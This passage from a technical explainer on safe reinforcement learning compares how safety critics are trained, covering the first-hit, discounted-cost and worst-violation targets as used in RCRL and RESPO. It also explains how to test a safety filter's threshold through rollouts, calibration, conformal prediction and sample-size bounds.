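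The states in which the constraint can be satisfied aren't known in advance, so RCRL trains a second network to output a separate penalty multiplier for each state. The multiplier stays finite where the policy can satisfy the constraint, but rises to a fixed maximum where no policy can, making safety outweigh reward in those states.

Yu and colleagues first tested this on a simple system with two state variables, where the learned safe region closely matched a numerical solution. They then trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a circle that extended above and below the permitted range of heights, 0.5 to 1.5 metres. RCRL learned to stay within the limits and followed the circle closely where it could. The discounted-cost method earned more reward but broke the limits, which makes this circle easier to follow. On three navigation tasks with distance sensors, RCRL had the fewest violations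 and comparable or better reward. Early in training, however, it caused more violations because it explored close to the boundary of the safe region.

These results are stronger evidence for RCRL as a whole than for its choice of target. The worst-violation critic received a margin showing how close the quadrotor was to a limit, while the cost critic received only a flag after a violation. RCRL also used a multiplier for every state and a limit of zero, while the cost method used a single multiplier and a limit on the average. In the quadrotor experiment, the learning rate for the cost method's multiplier was 500 to 3,000 times higher than RCRL's. Any of these differences could affect the balance between reward and safety.

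### RESPO's objection

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) argues that the worst violation gives a weak learning signal. If the robot shortens its drive through the puddle from three steps to one, the worst margin stays at +0.1, but the discounted cost falls from 2.94 to 0.99. Minimising only the worst violation therefore does not favour the shorter drive. Once a large violation is unavoidable, smaller ones add no penalty.

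Their method, RESPO, learns two safety values. One is the discounted cost. The other, p, comes from the backup

p(s) = max(I(s), γ × p(s′))

Because I is a yes-or-no flag, p is the first-hit value, although Ganai and colleagues introduce it as a probability of violation. RESPO uses p to decide how much reward should count. The policy maximises

(1 − p) × (expected reward − multiplier × cost value) − p × cost value

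When p is close to 0, the policy is trained to increase reward while the multiplier pushes its cost towards zero. Reward has almost no influence when p is close to 1, and the policy is trained to reduce the total cost.

Minimizing the discounted total cost can bring a machine back to safety after a violation. If the machine returns to a permanently safe region, its total cost is limited. If it never returns, it keeps violating the constraint, and its total cost grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic system, a large enough γ gives returning a lower total cost than not returning whenever a return is possible.

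In one example, a point must keep its position and speed within limits. From a start where a violation was unavoidable, RESPO returned to the safe region and RCRL didn't. But the violation signal was only 0 or 1, so every state where a violation was unavoidable had a worst violation of 1, and RCRL had almost nothing to improve. A graded margin would at least have encouraged RCRL to make the largest violation smaller, though not to return sooner.

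A more direct test kept RESPO's p but replaced its cost value with the worst violation, and the total cost became very high. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the target. However, success was measured by total cost, which favoured the cost critic because that is what it predicts, apart from discounting. Another version left out p but kept the cost value and a limit of zero. It had few violations and almost no reward. So in this method, the two predictions work better together than either does alone.

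The same study also allows a useful comparison between RCRL and a method called Feasible Actor-Critic. Both used a multiplier network, a limit of zero and the same code base. The main difference was that RCRL constrained the worst violation, while Feasible Actor-Critic constrained the discounted cost.

| Task | Worst violation | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car driving to a goal | Low reward, low cost | Low reward, low cost |
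| Robot pressing buttons among moving obstacles | High reward, high cost | Low reward, low cost |
| Drone flying in a circle | Low reward, low cost | Fairly high reward, low cost |
| Ball moving under a speed limit | High reward, high cost | Low reward, low cost |

In the button task, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. RESPO had close to zero violations in the drone and ball tasks. Each method had five training runs per task.

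The cost method earned low rewards because its multiplier could grow too large. A discounted cost can't be negative, so with a limit of zero, nothing pushes the multiplier back down after it rises. In the car and button tasks, its average grew to as much as nine times RESPO's multiplier. RESPO slows this growth by giving little weight to states where p is high.

RCRL was at a similar disadvantage in the 2023 comparison. Ganai and colleagues (2023) set the safety signal to zero in every safe state, whereas Yu and colleagues (2022) used a signed margin that becomes negative as clearance increases, which lets the multiplier fall again in safe states. The 2022 study therefore gave the worst-violation critic a richer signal than the cost critic, and the 2023 study removed that advantage. This may partly explain why they reached opposite conclusions.

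### How RESPO fared in 2026

Simsir and colleagues compared RADPO with RESPO and other baselines on ten simulated tasks. RADPO achieved higher reward and lower cost than every baseline on the two circling tasks, and the highest reward on the two tasks with goals and hazards. Results were mixed on the six tasks with speed limits, and other methods did better than RADPO on two.

This is a weak test of RESPO's targets. RESPO kept its cost limit of zero while the other constrained methods were allowed a cost of 25, so lower reward was to be expected. It also trained for only 1 or 3 million steps per task, compared with 9 million in its original experiments. RESPO trains on recent data, whereas RADPO reuses old data and can learn more from few steps. Simsir and colleagues tuned several of RESPO's settings on selected tasks, but tuning doesn't remove these differences.

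### Comparing targets for a veto

All of these comparisons between targets use the critic to train a policy rather than to veto actions. In training, an adjustable multiplier can compensate for a badly scaled score. If every score doubles, the multiplier can halve and the policy learns the same behaviour, but a filter with a fixed ε would veto different actions.

A cleaner comparison would train every critic on the same recordings, which would include the failure flag, the costs and the margin for every step. Each critic would predict outcomes under the same later behaviour and train until its scores stopped changing. The tester would then set each critic's threshold so that all of them veto the same share of actions, and count the failures that remain. To separate the effect of the target from that of a richer signal, the tester could also train a worst-violation critic on the flag alone.

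Giving every critic the same γ would make the comparison unfair. At γ = 0.99, as calculated earlier, a first-hit critic with ε = 0.1 detects our robot's certain fall up to 229 steps ahead, while a worst-violation critic with Fisac's discount and a threshold of zero detects it only up to 109 steps ahead. To match that shorter range at ε = 0.1, the tester would have to lower the first-hit critic's γ to about 0.979.

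## Testing whether the threshold means what it should

A threshold on a critic's output means what it should only if the critic accurately predicts its training target. Even then, the target may not be the quantity the user cares about. At γ = 0.9, a perfect first-hit critic gives our robot's dead end a score of 0.005, and more training won't change that. So a tester should compare the critic's predictions with the quantity it was trained to predict, then separately measure the failures the user cares about.

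### Setting up the rollouts

The critic, the task policy, the fallback and ε should all be frozen before testing, because otherwise the results come from a mixture of systems. This includes ε because a critic that evaluates filtered behaviour predicts something different at each threshold.

Most actions in ordinary operation score far from ε, so testing them reveals little about the filter's decisions. With ε = 0.1, the tester should sample many actions that score between 0.05 and 0.15. The filter blocks those above 0.1, so the tester has to turn it off for one step to test them, either in a simulator or on a rig where failures do no harm.

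After the tested action, the rollout follows the policy the critic evaluates. In Recovery RL, this is the task policy with its filter and recovery policy. For a critic that assumes the safest behaviour, the tester can only use the best available fallback. A fall may then result from a poor fallback rather than an error in the critic, but the user needs to know about it either way.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, test only one state from each recorded run. Neighbouring states share almost the same future, so states from the same run are not independent tests.

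The test should also use actions chosen by the filter's own selection rule. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) had a critic rank 50 candidate actions at each step for a robot arm pouring almonds into a pan. Higher-ranked actions generally gave safer runs, but always taking the top-ranked one was an exception, which they attribute to actions unlike those in the training data. A filter that picks the action with the lowest danger score can similarly favour actions whose danger the critic underestimates, and a test on randomly drawn actions would miss this.

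### Comparing the critic with its target

Each target requires a different calculation from the rollouts. The examples use γ = 0.99.

| Critic | Value of one rollout | Dead end | Puddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hit, falls only | γ^τ, or 0 if the robot never falls | 0.605 | 0 |
| Cost of 1 per violation | Discounted sum of the costs | 0.605 | 2.94 |
| Worst violation, Fisac's discount | The backup, applied backwards along the recorded margins | +0.41 | +0.09 |

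For the first two critics, the average over rollouts should match the score. The failure frequency is the wrong comparison for a first-hit critic. Every rollout in the dead end fails, so a correct score of 0.605 would look about 40 percentage points too low.

For a worst-violation critic, the tester should also record the sign and size of the undiscounted worst margin. In the dead end this margin is +1, but the correct discounted score at γ = 0.9 is −0.49, so the critic can match its target perfectly and still have the wrong sign. If outcomes are random and the backup averages inside the maximum, the average over rollouts can also be higher than the exact score, so a rollout average above the critic's score doesn't prove that training failed.

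Rollouts have to stop after some number of steps H, so the test misses whatever happens later. In a first-hit test, the missing part is at most γ^H, which is less than 0.01 after 460 steps at γ = 0.99. For a cost of up to 1 per step, the missing part can be 100 times larger, and getting it below 0.01 takes about 920 steps. Tabbara and colleagues fill in the missing part with the critic's estimate. After 200 steps at γ = 0.99, that estimate can still have a weight of 0.13, so the test partly relies on the critic it is testing.

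### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve groups actions by score and plots the average outcome against the average score in each group. Suppose a first-hit critic with ε = 0.1 gives these results:

| Score | Share of ordinary actions | Average score | Average γ^τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 6% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Above 0.10 | 4% | 0.40 | 0.38 |

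The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighted by how common each group is. Here it is only 0.006, even though the true value just below the threshold is twice the score. On average, the actions in that range should have been vetoed.

Calibration alone doesn't make a critic useful. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues point out that a predictor that always outputs the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't tell one situation from another. They therefore use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the final outcome, which also penalises uninformative predictions. In their tests on robots controlled by large pretrained models, several standard predictors scored barely better than the constant one.

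They also prove that the undiscounted value function gives the lowest possible squared error. So an exact critic for the undiscounted failure probability is calibrated to failure frequency, while an exact first-hit critic is calibrated to γ^τ.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) reports that when networks predict a robot's chance of staying safe, predictions above 0.5 are often too high and those below 0.5 are often too low. The overestimates are the dangerous error for a filter, because they make fairly safe actions look safer than they are. Isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to observed outcomes, was among the most effective corrections, but it can't repair a wrong ranking. If the dead end scores below the shortcut before the correction, it can't score above the shortcut afterward.

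A threshold that separates good runs from bad ones doesn't necessarily correspond to a known level of risk. Shithil and Liu set a threshold for each of three tasks using 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task, and got 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65. Because the sample was half failures by design, it doesn't show what risk a score of 0.44 represents in ordinary operation.

### Measuring failures on the real task

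The second stage starts the machine from its usual starting states, with the filter on, and counts failures over a whole mission. The result has to include the mission length. Jang and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, the chance of having stayed safe is eventually multiplied by the same factor at every step. If that factor is 0.9999 from the start, the machine has a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000.

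A test should count actual failures, not failures as measured by the signal that trained the critic. Tabbara and colleagues trained the CrossSafe filter on distances between simplified shapes but counted physical contacts as failures, because the shapes can overlap when nothing touches. *AnySafe* (2025) checks that a calibrated threshold keeps the machine at least the requested distance from a forbidden position.

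### Missed failures, false alarms and warning time

A missed failure is a dangerous action that the filter passes, and a false alarm is a safe action that it vetoes. These names vary between papers. Chen and colleagues, for example, use "false positive" for an unsafe state that the critic scores as safe.

Both rates depend on ε, and their practical effect depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed actions lead to failure, and the filter misclassifies 5 per cent of the dangerous actions and 5 per cent of the safe ones. It vetoes 95 dangerous actions and 495 safe ones, so 84 per cent of its vetoes are false alarms. Among the 9,410 actions it passes, 5 lead to failure.

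When outcomes are random, a single rollout can't show whether a veto was wrong. A filter with ε = 0.05 should veto our robot's shortcut, even though nine rollouts in ten will end safely. The tester has to repeat the rollout from the same state, or pool many actions with similar scores, and compare the estimated risk with the risk the user accepts.

Warning time is the number of steps between the first alarm and the failure. It is only useful when compared with the time the machine needs to avoid the failure. Chen and colleagues report it as a share of the time available, but 20 per cent of 200 steps may be ample while 99 per cent of 3 steps is too little. In the dead end, even a 49-step warning comes too late. A more direct test is to hand control to the fallback at the first alarm and count how many failures it prevents.

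### How many rollouts are enough

If the true risk of failure is p, the chance of no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is 0.048. A system with a risk of 5 per cent or more would therefore complete 59 rollouts without a failure less than one time in twenty, so that result supports a risk below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a risk below 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 rollouts without a failure.

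When k of the n rollouts fail, the same reasoning uses the chance of seeing k failures or fewer. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give the condition for a risk limit r and an allowed error β:

sum over i = 0 to k of C(n,i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i rollouts fail. With β = 0.05, the required numbers are:

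| Failures seen | Risk below 5% | Risk below 1% | Risk below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

These numbers apply when the tester fixes the number of rollouts in advance. Someone who runs 59 rollouts, sees a failure and continues until the total reaches 93 has had two chances to pass. Trying many thresholds causes a similar problem. If ten settings each have a true risk of 5 per cent, and each gets its own 59 rollouts, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about 40 per cent, so the chosen setting needs another test on new rollouts.

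Checking that a score is accurate takes more rollouts than ruling out a high risk. The tester may need about 860 rollouts to estimate an average γ^τ near 0.1 to within 0.02. The rollouts can come from many states with similar scores, but the result then applies to the group as a whole, not to each state.

For a cost budget, the event to count is an episode that exceeds the budget. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports upper limits on the probability of such an episode at 90 per cent confidence, using evaluations of 100 episodes. If none of the 100 episodes exceeded the budget, the limit would be 2.3 per cent. The method also uses a separate, correctly labelled sample to decide which recordings are safe enough to train on. Flipping up to 30 per cent of the labels used for its safety score made the selection less precise but never led to a false certificate, because the guarantee depends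 on the correctly labelled sample and not on the quality of the score.

### Why rollouts can't confirm safety for ever

Every 49-step rollout in the dead end is safe, so even a million of them would miss the fall at step 50. Any finite rollout length has the same problem. Three hundred 1,000-step missions without a failure support a mission risk below 1 per cent, but they don't show what happens at step 1,001. Extending the result to longer missions requires an assumption, such as a constant risk per step, which would be false if a battery drains or a joint wears.

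Jang and colleagues note that for many noisy machines, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. When permanent safety is possible, establishing it takes an argument about every state the machine could reach. This can be a proof by induction, which shows that no state that passes the test is a failure, and that from each passing state the controller's action leads only to states that also pass. Checking this single step is enough to cover a run of any length that starts in a passing state.

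### Statistical checks of learned values

Sampling can also show how far to shift a threshold. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, certify regions for a simulated racing drone that has to overtake another. Their local check works like this:

1. Draw a ball of states around a point on the edge of a region that an earlier check has certified.
2. Simulate the learned policy from 158 random states in the ball.
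3. If any run fails, shrink the ball to exclude the nearest failing start, then draw a new sample.
4. If every run succeeds, trust the learned policy inside the ball.

The paper's general formula requires 158 samples to show with 99.9 per cent confidence that the risk is at most 10 per cent. A simple count with no failures would need only 66. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the final batch, not the whole process of shrinking and retrying. They also state that it applies to states drawn in the verification test, not to those the drone meets in flight. A drone that spends most of its time near one edge of the ball could fail more than 10 per cent of the time.

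Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained five worst-violation critics for a simulated car overtaking on a two-way road. Using 10,000 states, they compared each critic with rollouts of its safe policy and calculated a correction large enough to cover its underestimates of danger in at least 94 per cent of cases. This method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to bound the next one, provided the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

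The filter then used the corrected scores. Without a filter, the car broke a constraint in 46 per cent of runs. The critic with the smallest correction (0.87) reduced this to 2 per cent, but the critic with the largest (2.37) reduced it only to 22 per cent. Applying the large correction changed the distribution it was calculated from. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that it made the safe policy take over much earlier than in training, in states where that policy had little experience.

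Their remedy is to test complete runs of the final system. A filter combining all five critics had violations in 2 of 50 runs (4 per cent). By the formula above, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk of a violation in a run is below about 12 per cent. Certifying a risk below 1 per cent would take hundreds more runs, even if none of them failed.

The 94 per cent also covers all sampled states, not just those the filter passes. If only a few states pass, most of the errors could be among them. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead chooses a correction that limits the share of unsafe states among those that pass, which is closer to what a threshold should mean. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of correction and notes that its size can vary with γ, so a designer who changes γ has to repeat the test.

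Lin and Bansal applied their test to a learned safe region for three simulated vehicles. They found 731 failures among 3,684,118 sampled states, which supports the claim, with 90 per cent confidence, that at least 99.979 per cent of the region is safe. They also proved that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation, which draws conclusions from randomly sampled cases, give the same bound here, so reporting both would add no evidence.

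### Formal checks

Formal verification tries to cover every state in a region, with no sampling error. Ganai and colleagues note that values learned by reinforcement learning need such verification before the guarantees of reachability theory apply to them. One method uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast nearby states can move apart. If the gap can grow by 10 per cent per step, two states 0.1 metres apart could be 1.7 metres apart after 30 steps. To certify every state near a tested one, the verifier has to allow for the full 1.7 metres, so it may reject many safe states.

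Smith and colleagues measure the gaps in simulation instead. This is less cautious, but it makes the result statistical. Their proof allows a 10 per cent error at each step separately, but the certificate relies on all the steps together. By their formula, bounding 30 steps jointly would take about 740 samples, not 158.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines the two approaches for machines without a known model. It learns a model, uses conformal prediction to estimate how wrong that model could be, and checks whether the machine would stay safe for K steps given errors of that size. The guarantee holds only at the chosen confidence level and for those K steps. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a region with such a guarantee can still differ greatly from the full set of states the machine could reach, so it may leave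 out a rare route to failure.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The filter vetoes only just before failure | γ is too small, or training was too short for danger to reach earlier states | Compare the score with the discounted value from rollouts. If they match, the cause is γ |
| The filter vetoes almost everything | An undiscounted backup settled on false danger, the cost continues after failure, or a sign-keeping critic has a threshold below zero | Look up the score of a state that is certainly safe |
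| "Probabilities" exceed 1 | The critic adds up repeated violations, or its output has no upper limit | Check whether the failure flag keeps adding to the total after the first failure |
| Decisions change when the margin is rescaled | ε was not rescaled with it, or only one side or one constraint changed scale under Fisac's discount | Multiply the whole margin and ε by 10. An exact critic's decisions should stay the same |
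| Certain but distant failures pass | The discounted score falls below ε, the horizon is too short, or time-outs count as safe endings | Replay a certain failure and find the step where the score first exceeds ε |
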